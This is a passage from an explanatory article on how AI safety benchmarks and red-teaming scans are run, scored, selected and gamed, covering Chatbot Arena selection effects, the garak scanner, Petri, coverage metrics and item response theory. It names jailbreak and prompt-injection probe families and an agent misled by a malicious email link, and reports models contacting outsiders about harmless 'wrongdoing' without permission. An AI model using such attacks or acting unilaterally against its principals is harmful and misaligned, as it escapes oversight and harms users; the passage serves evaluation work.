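A's developer does the same and finds a favourable configuration 90% of the time. Each company could then publish a real result in which its own model wins.

Reporting only the best configuration also inflates a single model's score. If a model's scores across configurations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten random configurations will on average score almost 8 points above the mean. A reader who sees only the best result cannot correct for this without knowing how many configurations the developer tried.

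Developers also decide which benchmarks to report. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), model comparisons have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where developers highlight results on selected benchmarks.

The best-documented case of selective publication involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. As Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the reply they prefer. The leaderboard turns these votes into chess-style ratings. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time.

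*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from Cohere Labs, Ai2, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, reports that a small group of developers could test several versions of a model privately on the Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. The most any one company tested privately was 27 versions, according to the conference abstract.

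Each rating is estimated from a limited number of votes, so some versions of a model are rated too high by chance. A developer who tests ten versions and publishes only the highest rating tends to pick one of these, an advantage that a competitor who submits one model doesn't have. The statistical method behind the ratings assumes that nobody has selected the results in this way. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

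Some of the gain from private testing can be legitimate. If the ten versions differ, the developer may have found a better model, and the public benefits when it is released. The researchers therefore also submitted multiple private versions to the real Arena, and they report that a developer can gain an advantage even when the underlying models are identical, in which case all of the advantage comes from selection.

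LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanks the researchers and announces plans to improve the Arena, but disputes several facts. For instance, *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 8.8%, while LMArena cites official statistics showing 40.9%. That correction affects the paper's claim that proprietary models benefit most, but not its argument about selection, which would hold regardless of the mix of models.

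A developer can also tune a version of a model for the leaderboard. In podcast remarks that Willison quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick that could be near the top of the Arena. The version that Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower. The published rating may be accurate for the tuned version, but users don't get that version.

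### The case that rankings are steadier than scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings have often been reliable where scores have not. He makes this argument in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that introduces his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025).

Hardt's evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s, when the main benchmark was ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. Researchers found that models ranked in largely the same order on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in only ten categories. Others built ImageNot, which resembled ImageNet only in size, from noisy web images. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But accuracy did not carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings,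 rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

This doesn't contradict *SafetyRepro*, because the image researchers changed the dataset and retrained each model, while Li, Fan and Zhuang kept the questions and the trained models and changed the harness. Hardt also writes that the stability of the ImageNet period does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking of language models. Quanta Magazine's interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) introduces him as someone who considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

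The order of two models in a combined ranking can depend on which other models take part. Suppose a benchmark ranks models on three tasks and adds up the ranks, with the lowest total winning. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on the third, so A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Then two weaker models join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. B still has 5, but A now has 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and falls behind B, although neither model's replies have changed.

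His other reason is that developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and some models have seen more material resembling the test tasks than others, so a weaker model may rank higher. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, proposes training every model further on the same task-related data before the test. They tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, according to the 2025 version of the paper. Rankings disagreed strongly between benchmarks before the extra training, even for related tasks and for models from the same family, but became consistent after it.

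The method measures what a model can achieve after adaptation, and the researchers say that direct testing remains useful for judging a model as released. The distinction matters for safety scores because a model given extra training on when to refuse may refuse very differently from the released version. A buyer could not use a stable ranking after that training to judge which released model is safer.

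### When an order is likely to hold

How often a change of configuration reverses the ranking of two models depends on the average gap between them relative to how much that gap varies between configurations. Suppose model A's lead over model B follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. B comes out ahead in about 2% of configurations if A's average lead is 10 points, and in about 34% if it is 2 points.

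On each of the four *SafetyRepro* benchmarks with 48 configurations, the models' average scores differed by at most 9 points, while each model's own score varied by at least 32 points across configurations, so frequent reversals are unsurprising. The image models in Hardt's examples come from nearly a decade of rapid improvement, so the gaps between them may often have been larger.

Larger models' scores varied less across settings than smaller models' scores on only some benchmarks. Li, Fan and Zhuang tested one larger model from each of two of the three families, using the simplest settings: greedy decoding, no worked examples, the bare or detailed template, and either scoring rule. The table shows the difference between each model's highest and lowest scores, in percentage points.

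| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5 7B | Qwen-2.5 32B | Yi-1.5 9B | Yi-1.5 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.4 | 63.1 | 21.7 | 27.5 |
| BBQ | 44.5 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| ToxiGen | 21.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| XSTest | 34.6 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The larger models' scores hardly varied with the setup on ToxiGen and XSTest. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, they varied slightly more than the smaller models' scores did. Both families showed this pattern, but four models and at most four configurations are too few to generalize from, and the study included no commercial models. Even where large models' scores vary less across setups, their ranking could still change, because the models may also score closer together.

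What counts as a stable ranking depends on the number of models. In a list of ten, neighbours can swap freely while the rank correlation stays high, because models far apart, such as the first and last, may never change places. If each of the nine neighbouring pairs had an independent 5% chance of swapping, the complete order would survive a change of setup only 63% of the time (0.95⁹). The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues gives mixed support to Hardt's view that rankings hold up better than scores. On CyberMetric, the average score rose sharply while the order stayed broadly similar, but on MMLU-CS the order partly reversed.

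## How probe sets are built and chosen

Evaluators often use the probes that come with a tool. garak (2026), an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, is a useful example because its documentation describes its defaults in detail. It sends a model prompts designed to make the model misbehave, for instance by writing malware or ignoring its system prompt, and reports how often the prompts succeed.

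### What happens in a garak run

In garak, a probe is a family of prompts that share a technique or goal. A *generator* connects to the model under test, and a *detector* grades the model's replies. Garak uses "harness" only for the component that coordinates these parts. It takes the probes in alphabetical order, sends their prompts to the model and passes the replies to each probe's recommended detector.

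By default, garak sends each prompt five times. Some probes can produce any number of prompts, and garak sets a soft limit of about 256 for these, so one such probe yields up to about 1,280 replies. The detector scores each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a *hit*, meaning that the attack succeeded. Users can change the number of times each prompt is sent, the prompt limit and the hit threshold.

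Many probes also list extra detectors, which garak runs only on request and which can change the result considerably. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, includes a garak result for Mistral Small 24B in which two detectors graded the same 256 replies. A classifier for toxic comments passed all of them, while a detector that looks for listed trigger words passed only 164 (64.1%).

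### Which probes run

Each probe in garak has an `active` flag. If the user selects nothing, garak runs every active probe, according to its *run.spec selection grammar*. *Getting Started* describes this as running "all the probes", but inactive probes run only when a user names them.

NVIDIA also sells the scanner's functions to companies as part of a service called Auditor, which has its own default list of probes. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* puts a default run at about 79,070 requests, with three replies per prompt, which implies roughly 26,000 prompts. The default list leaves out a probe that uses audio, one that leads the model towards a harmful request over several turns, and five that use plainly harmful questions without any attack technique.

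garak groups its probes in several ways. A *module* collects probes that use a similar technique. A *tier* ranks a probe's importance:

- **Tier 1:** a low pass rate may be a problem, and so may a result worse than that of comparable models.
- **Tier 2:** only a result worse than that of comparable models may be a problem.
- **Tier 3:** the importance of the result depends on how people will use the model.
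- **Tier 9:** the probe is outdated, unstable, a duplicate of another or not adversarial.

Garak's maintainers favour security over content safety when they assign probes to tiers. They reason that rude output may embarrass a model's owner but doesn't by itself endanger a system or its data. A company building a chatbot for children might put content safety first. The maintainers don't apply the principle strictly, since one probe for ethnic slurs is in tier 1.

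*Tags* connect probes to outside classifications of risk. For example, a probe that asks for Windows 10 product keys has the tag `owasp:llm06`, which refers to an entry in a numbered list of language model risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The probe's other tags come from AVID and two other classifications.

To narrow the set, users write one or more selectors after the option `--spec`:

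| Selector | Effect |
|---|---|
| `probes.promptinject` | Runs the active probes in one module |
| `probes.lmrc.SlurUsage` | Runs one named probe |
| `tier:2` | Runs probes in tiers 1 and 2 |
| `tag:owasp:llm01` | Runs probes with a tag that starts with these characters |
| `-probes.dan.DanInTheWild` | Leaves out one named probe |
| `intent:S003` | Limits certain flexible probes to illegal goods, services and similar goals |

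Older guides use the options `--probes` and `--probe_tags` instead. The October 2026 version still accepts them but marks them deprecated. With these options, a tag can only narrow the list of probes, as NVIDIA's *Selecting Probes* explains. A user who names a module and a tag gets only the probes that match both.

### Two runs on one model

Suppose an evaluator scans the same model twice:

```
garak --target_type openai --target_name gpt-5-nano
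garak --target_type openai --target_name gpt-5-nano --spec tag:owasp:llm01
```

The first command runs every active garak probe. The second runs only those tagged with OWASP's code for prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that tries to override its instructions. `promptinject.HijackHateHumans` is one of these probes. Both runs use the same detectors, threshold and number of replies per prompt.

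The second run doesn't test whether the model gives out Windows product keys, because that probe's OWASP tag is `owasp:llm06`. It also doesn't test whether the model helps a user bully someone. AVID lists no OWASP tag for that probe, only one tag from a set of risk cards and one from AVID's own classification. The tag selector probably also excludes probes for invented software packages, false claims and copied newspaper articles, since OWASP treats misinformation and leaks of information as separate risks from prompt injection. The evaluator can check exactly which probes are excluded by running `--list_probes` with and without the selector and comparing the lists.

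These gaps are hard to see in the second report, which has the same layout as the first, with pass rates, confidence intervals and grades. As garak's *Reporting* explains, the program adds an entry to the results after each probe and detector pair finishes. A probe that never ran therefore has no entry, and a reader who doesn't know the full list of probes won't notice that it is missing. The log contains every prompt and reply, so an auditor can work out what the run tested, but has to look elsewhere to find which other probes it could have run.

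Filtering by tag also depends on the people who assign the tags. If someone forgot to add the OWASP code to a relevant probe, the second run skips that probe as well.

### How to read the results

For each probe and detector, garak gives the *attack success rate*, which is the share of all replies that are hits. A prompt may have a success rate of only 20%, but an attacker who sends it a few times will probably get what they want.

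The report therefore also includes *hit@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a prompt with n replies, of which c are hits,

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one hit in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@3 is 1 − 4/10 = 60%, and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages the result over the probe's prompts.

Hit@5 can differ even when the success rate is the same. Suppose a probe has five prompts with five replies each. If every prompt produces one hit, the success rate is 5/25, or 20%, and hit@5 is 100%. If one prompt produces all five hits, the success rate is still 20%, but hit@5 falls to 20%. An attacker willing to retry would succeed with any of the prompts in the first case, but with only one in the second.

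garak also compares the model with a "bag" of reference models. garak's *Calibration* defines the relative result as a Z-score:

Z = (model's pass rate − mean pass rate of the bag) / standard deviation of the bag

A Z-score of 0 is average, and anything above +1 counts as much better than average. The score only compares a model with the reference models, so a high score doesn't mean the model is safe. If the reference models pass 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a model that passes 30% of the time has a Z-score of +1 even though 70% of the attacks on it succeed.

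The maintainers also choose the models in the bag. They look for recent ones of various sizes, take at most two from any provider, and prefer open models because these are easier to test. A buyer comparing closed commercial models may therefore find the "average" less relevant. When the maintainers update the bag, a model's Z-score can change even if its replies haven't.

The program sorts pass rates and Z-scores into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and can combine the grades into one number. To do this, it takes the lower of the two grades for each probe and detector, computes one harmonic mean for tier 1 and another for tier 2, and averages the two means, giving tier 1 twice the weight. Suppose the tier 1 grades are 5, 5, 5 and 1 and the tier 2 grades are all 4. The harmonic mean of tier 1 is 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.5, well below the ordinary average of 4, so one bad result has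 a large effect. The combined score is (2 × 2.5 + 4) / 3 = 3.0.

The score would have been 4.7 if a selector had removed the failed probe. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that using the score in place of the full report is a security risk "without exceptions". The program prints a checksum with the score, and scores with different checksums are not comparable. garak's *FAQ* says that scores from different probes within a run are not comparable either, and that the results do not have scientific validity.

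### Four sources of probes

garak starts from known attacks. Anyone can propose a probe, but the maintainers decide whether to include it. garak's *Writing a Probe* asks for something new, with a research article or an experiment showing that it works, and sets about 30 prompts as a reasonable minimum. The maintainers are selective partly because every probe costs users time and money on each run.

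These rules keep out speculative and repetitive probes, but they also mean someone has to discover and demonstrate an attack before garak can test for it. The collection therefore lacks techniques that attackers keep secret. It also lacks most ordinary requests, so garak's report gives little indication of whether a model refuses too much. Fewer probes cover long conversations and tools, though AppSec Santa, a site about security software, reports that version 0.15.0 added a multi-turn probe and one for agents' tools. Garak can translate prompts into another language, but speakers of that language wouldn't necessarily use the translated attacks.

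Traditionally, each garak probe ties a technique to one goal. *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* (2026), a newer approach in garak, separates the two, so one technique can run against many goals, which the documentation calls intents. It also distinguishes what a model does under attack from what it does when simply asked. If a model provides product keys on request, an attack that obtains them reveals no further weakness. CAS was still experimental in July 2026. Its list of behaviours is deliberately incomplete and covers those that appear in the literature on attacks or in discussions of alignment.

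An evaluator can instead start from a list of hazards and write prompts for each. MLCommons, an industry consortium, did this for AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots that it released in December 2024. The list has 12 categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy and specialised advice. An MLCommons working group chose the categories, and contractors wrote thousands of prompts. The consortium keeps many of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

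When developers start from a list of hazards, they write probes for a serious harm even if nobody has published an attack for it. Readers can also check the list for missing categories. But a harm outside the 12 categories gets no probes. Each prompt in the 2024 benchmark is a single message, so the benchmark doesn't test how a chatbot behaves after an hour of conversation or when it can use tools. MLCommons began with English and has added other languages one at a time.

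When probes come from real user traffic, users decide what the model is asked. The mix of requests is roughly what the product will face, and most are harmless, so the evaluator can see needless refusals as well as harmful replies. The developer usually holds the logs, so outsiders have to rely on conversations that users agree to share.

A sample of user traffic will usually miss the rarest and most dangerous requests. If one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to build a weapon, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Privacy filters may remove medical and legal conversations, where bad advice could do the most harm. Traffic also excludes people who don't use the product, perhaps because it works badly in their language.

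In a long conversation, a user's third message responds to the old model's second reply. If the evaluator replays the user's messages to a new model, they may no longer make sense.

Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, released in October 2025, avoids that problem by having a model play the user. An evaluator writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore, such as "Give the model a job in a company's accounts department, let it discover falsified safety records, and see whether it contacts anyone without permission." An auditing model turns this into a conversation by writing the user's messages and inventing the tools' results. Another model then grades the transcript on qualities such as deception and flattery.

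The first release came with 111 seed instructions, mostly about behaviours that worry safety researchers. The person who writes the seeds chooses which situations the test explores, and the auditing model determines how each one unfolds. Anthropic found that models sometimes tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. An evaluator who had written seeds only about serious fraud would have missed this.

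Petri can test long conversations and tool use, but its seeds include few everyday requests. The auditing model also limits what Petri can find. It may write an unconvincing company email, fail to think of an effective follow-up, or write less natural messages in some languages than in English. Two target models can receive quite different conversations from the same seed, which makes the models harder to compare.

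| Source of probes | Who decides | Languages | Long conversations | Tool use | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard list (AILuminate, 2024 version) | A working group and hired writers | English at first | None | None | Few |
| Known attacks (garak) | Maintainers and contributors | Translation available | Some | Some | Few |
| User traffic | Users, and whoever filters the logs | Those of current users | Yes, but hard to replay | Only if the product has tools | Most |
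| Audit scenarios (Petri) | Seed writers and the auditing model | Those the auditing model writes well | Yes | Yes, simulated | Few |

An evaluator can combine these sources, but needs a measure of coverage to compare the combined probe set with the situations that matter. Adding more prompts does not guarantee better coverage.

### Fixed and adaptive probes

A *fixed* probe consists of prompts written before the test, and every model receives the same ones. In an *adaptive* probe, later prompts depend on the model's replies, so a refusal can be followed by a different attempt.

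According to *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the scanner's page on the Python software index PyPI, several of garak's attack families, including AutoDAN, GCG and TAP, come in two versions. The live version generates new attacks during the run, and the saved version reuses a stored set. NVIDIA's table of probes shows that Auditor's default list has only the saved versions of these three. The list does include one live probe, `atkgen.Tox`, which tries to draw toxic replies from the model.

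Saved attacks cost less to run and make results easier to repeat. A developer can send them to last month's model and this month's to see whether the new one does worse. But whoever generated the attacks had not seen the replies of the model now under test. If the prompts are public, the developer may also have trained the model to refuse them. The model can then pass the test but still fail when someone uses the same technique with different wording.

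A public prompt set can help an attacker even when the model rarely fails on it. Suppose a model fails on 1% of 1,000 public prompts. A customer may find that rate reassuring, but an attacker who runs the same test will find ten prompts that work and can use any of them.

A model can pass every prompt in a test and still be vulnerable to attack. If it withstands 1,000 randomly drawn prompts, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. If an attacker then makes 1,000 new, independent attempts, each with a 0.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A determined attacker would probably do better by learning from each refusal what to try next. The upper limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker can use other kinds.

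Adaptive probes come closer to this kind of attacker, but their results depend on how capable the attacking program is and how many attempts it gets. A model that withstands a weak attacker for 20 turns may fail against a stronger one within five turns. Adaptive results are also harder to compare across models, because each model faces different prompts. An evaluator can use a fixed set to check whether a new version of a model is worse than the last, and adaptive probes to search for failures that the fixed set doesn't reveal.

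## How coverage is measured and what it leaves out

Coverage is how much of the range of relevant situations a probe set reaches. Nobody can list every situation a language model might encounter, so evaluators measure coverage against something they can count, such as a list of categories, a grid of combinations, a collection of texts, or the results of earlier models. A probe set can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

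### Listed categories

The simplest measure is the share of listed categories that have at least one probe:

category coverage = categories with at least one probe / all categories on the list

If a company's safety policy has 40 rules, its testers can check that at least one probe tries to make the model break each rule. This quickly shows which rules they forgot to test. *Inverting the Shield* (2026), which describes a system that generates tests from written policies, measures the system's output this way.

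When coverage is measured by counting categories, a category with one probe counts as much as a category with a thousand, so 12 probes would be enough to cover all 12 of AILuminate's hazards. Requiring 30 probes per category helps only if the 30 differ in ways that matter. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) charts which risks 40 benchmarks cover. Most risk categories are the main subject of at least one benchmark, but testing can still be narrow in categories that look well covered. None of the 40 checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when its scaffold summarises a long conversation.

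A list also reflects what its writers expected. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) analyses 210 benchmarks and finds that most test known types of risk with fixed triggers. It recommends that developers state which risks a benchmark excludes and what they assumed about how people will use the model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population that testers had in mind and the people who use the system. An evaluation could cover 100% of a list written for American users and still omit a type of mobile-payment fraud that mainly affects people in Kenya.

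### Combinations

A model might refuse to discuss weapons in English and refuse most role-play requests in Swahili, yet comply with a role-play about weapons in Swahili. To look for such failures, an evaluator can combine every hazard with every request style and language. With 10 hazards, 8 request styles (such as a direct question or a role-play) and 5 languages, this gives 10 × 8 × 5 = 400 combinations.

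Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. For groups of t values, the measure is

t-way coverage = t-way combinations that appear in some probe / all possible t-way combinations

The example has 80 pairs of hazard and style, 50 of hazard and language, and 40 of style and language, or 170 in total. A set of 80 probes can cover them all. If the hazards are numbered 0 to 9, the styles 0 to 7 and the languages 0 to 4, the set has one probe for each hazard *h* and style *s*, written in the language whose number is the remainder when *h* + *s* is divided by 5. The table shows the language number for each probe.

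| Hazards | Style 0 | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 | Style 4 | Style 5 | Style 6 | Style 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 and 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 and 9 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The probes form a grid with a row for each hazard, a column for each style and one language in each cell. Every row and every column contains all five languages, so each hazard and each style appears in every language. Covering all 80 pairs of hazard and style takes at least 80 probes, because each probe contains only one pair. If the evaluator instead picked 80 of the 400 possible combinations of hazard, style and language at random, the set would miss about a third of those pairs on average.

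The 80 probes cover all the pairs but only 20% of the 400 three-way combinations. If the model fails only on one combination of hazard, style and language, there is an 80% chance that no probe covers it. A probe can also miss a failure in a combination it does cover. If the model fails 30% of the time there, a single attempt passes 70% of the time. The grid also contains only the dimensions that the evaluator thought of, and this one leaves out conversation length.

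### Spread in meaning

Lists and grids depend on someone sorting probes into categories. An alternative is to compare the texts themselves. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual distance between two embeddings u and v is the cosine distance,

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The average distance between probes shows how varied they are. To measure coverage, an evaluator also needs a reference collection, such as a sample of real user requests. *Inverting the Shield* counts a reference text as covered if its nearest probe is closer than a threshold τ:

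coverage = Σ_b w_b · [ min_g d(b, g) < τ ]

Here b is a reference text, w_b is its weight (the weights sum to 1), g is a probe, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the reference texts are four equally weighted user requests, with nearest probes at distances of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. Coverage is 50% with a threshold of 0.3 and 75% with a threshold of 0.4. A different embedding model would also change the distances, so the percentage means little by itself. The measure is more useful for finding groups of user requests that have no probe nearby.

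Requests can differ widely in wording and still expose the same failure. An agent told to "pay Smith's invoice" may pick a Smith without asking if the address book lists two. If it lists only one, the same request has the same embedding but can't expose this fault. A request to book "the hotel we used last time" has a very different meaning, but it may expose the same fault if two hotels fit the description. An evaluator who adds hotel, restaurant and flight requests will see the spread of embeddings increase while repeatedly testing one weakness.

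### What passing a benchmark leaves untested

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, measured coverage by failures instead of meaning. Their software, SafeAudit, treats an unsafe action as new if the precautions that would fix a benchmark's known failures don't prevent it. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools, lists realistic sequences of tool calls and considers how each could go wrong. It then turns these into specific test cases with different users and different degrees of freedom for the agent.
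2. Another prompt turns each case in the existing benchmark into a safety rule that would have prevented the failure. An algorithm keeps a small set of rules that together deal with all the benchmark's unsafe cases, and a person removes duplicates.
3. The software adds the rules to the agent's system prompt one at a time. After each addition it reruns the new cases that are still unsafe and drops those that a judge now calls safe.
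4. The cases left at the end are uncovered.

uncovered rate = generated cases still unsafe after all the rules / all generated cases

The cases don't assume a malicious user. In one, the agent had to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. It replied to the right email but took the link from a forwarded email that may have been malicious.

Chen and colleagues audited three agent safety benchmarks. They used four environments from each, such as email or health, and 500 generated cases per environment. The table gives the uncovered rate, averaged over the four environments.

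| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

With GPT-4o-mini, SafeAudit's rate of uncovered cases averaged 45% across all 12 environments. The average was 23% when a model simply wrote unsafe cases from a description of the agent, and 30% for an earlier method that starts from risk categories. SafeAudit found the most uncovered cases in 31 of the 36 comparisons. In two environments where the researchers increased the number of cases, the rate rose and then levelled off.

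These results are good evidence that an agent can follow every lesson of a benchmark and still act unsafely with the same tools. They are weaker evidence of how complete each benchmark is, because the uncovered rate also depends on the agent. In the same five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5 had uncovered rates of 7% to 13% and Qwen3-32B had 28% to 46%. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rate partly to its ability to apply the rules to new cases.

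The measured rates also depend on the grader. Switching to a GPT-4.1 judge lowered the email rate from 56% to 46% and raised the rate for a banking environment from 38% to 44%. The step-by-step procedure may also understate the problem, since one safe verdict removes a case for good. If an agent fails a case 90% of the time with or without the rules, the case has a 35% chance of remaining after ten rounds (0.9¹⁰). Finally, the rates are percentages of cases that a language model generated, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of real situations are unsafe.

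### Information

Another approach to choosing probes ignores their content and looks at how earlier models did on them. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, treats each question as an item with its own statistical properties. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model with ability θ passes an item is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An item's difficulty b is the ability θ at which a model has a 50% chance of passing it. The item's discrimination a determines how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. For safety tests, "ability" means the tendency to give replies the benchmark counts as safe. Software estimates a and b for every item, and θ for every model, from a table of past results.

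The *Fisher information* of an item measures how much one answer helps to pin down θ:

I(θ) = a² · P(θ) · (1 − P(θ))

Suppose a model has ability θ = 0. An item with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 0 gives it a 50% chance of passing, so the information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. If the difficulty rises to 3, the chance falls to about 0.25% and the information to 0.01. About 100 of these harder items would provide as much information as the first one. When items are independent given θ, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. So 25 items with an information of 1 each give a standard error of about 0.2.

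*Adaptive testing* uses this formula during the run. The harness starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, sends the item with the most information at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. Items get harder after a pass and easier after a failure, so two models can take quite different tests and still be placed on the same scale. But their raw pass rates are no longer comparable, because the procedure keeps choosing items that each model has about an even chance of passing.

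### Shorter tests

In *tinyBenchmarks*, an early and influential attempt to shrink benchmarks, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. One of their methods groups questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, and keeps a representative of each group. They report that their best method estimated a model's MMLU accuracy with an average error of under 2%.

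The 100 questions are the same for every model. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) instead chose questions adaptively. They estimated the item parameters from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during training. They measured error by using a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, and counting how many places the prediction was off.

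| Questions per benchmark | Random questions, plain accuracy | Random questions, ability estimate | Adaptive questions, ability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 places | 14.1 places | 10.1 places |
| 100 | 16.9 places | 10.6 places | 8.7 places |
| 500 | 9.1 places | 8.4 places | 8.3 places |

Most of the improvement came from replacing accuracy with an ability estimate. Adaptive selection mattered mainly when there were few questions, though it also made scores fluctuate much less from one point in training to the next. It also avoids mislabelled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

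A single ability score is a poor fit for benchmarks that measure different things, so Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (September 2026) gives each model several. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of them from a safety suite. Without using information about what the benchmarks were for, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. A 10% subset of the questions gave nearly the same ranking of models on each dimension. BenchMIRT's predictions of whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly were right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions based on the model's overall score. But Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly held-out questions.

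In the largest safety study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected replies from 192 models on eight benchmarks of refusal, truthfulness and related behaviour. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptive items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run 50 probes per benchmark therefore gains little from choosing them adaptively, unless the aim is a combined score. For the combined score on all eight benchmarks, 25 adaptive items were about as accurate as 55 random ones, and the two methods had similar errors only beyond 100 items.

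### When the new model is better than the old ones

All these methods learn from earlier models which items matter. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested what happens when the new model differs from them. They compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing 50 items per new model. Each benchmark had results from at least 84 models.

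When the old and new models came at random from the same pool, most methods clearly beat the plain average of a random sample. One of the best and simplest methods took random items and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the full score from the answers. It cut the average error by 37%. The leading method from *tinyBenchmarks*, which chose its items carefully, cut it by 30%. But when the new models were the best in the pool and the old ones were weaker, most methods failed to beat the plain average.

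Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same problem with their own method, which picks questions that are informative about the full score without repeating each other. They used 30 earlier models and kept 10% of the questions. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Method | New models similar to the old | New models stronger than the old | New models from an unseen family |
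|---|---|---|---|
| Their own method | 1.9 | 11.4 | 1.9 |
| Item response method from *tinyBenchmarks* | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Plain average of random items | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Random items with a correction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

In the middle column, the old models came from the weaker half of the pool and the new ones from the top 30%. The most accurate method became one of the least accurate, and the rank correlation between its predictions and the true scores fell from 0.95 to 0.65. A new developer's models caused hardly any trouble, so what mattered in this experiment was the difference in strength. (The last column leaves out one of the seven benchmarks.)

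An adaptive test can't estimate how hard a question is if no earlier model answered it correctly, so it gives all such questions the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model soon reaches these questions, and from then on, as Hofmann and colleagues point out, the test can't distinguish finer levels of difficulty. They therefore recommend refitting the parameters regularly. Regressions that predict a full score from a pattern of answers have a similar problem, because they have no data on patterns that no earlier model produced.

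The correction in the last row, which Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted for this purpose, is more robust. It uses the earlier models to predict the new model's result on every question, then adjusts for how wrong the predictions were on the random sample:

estimate = average prediction on all questions + (actual score on the sample − average prediction on the sample)

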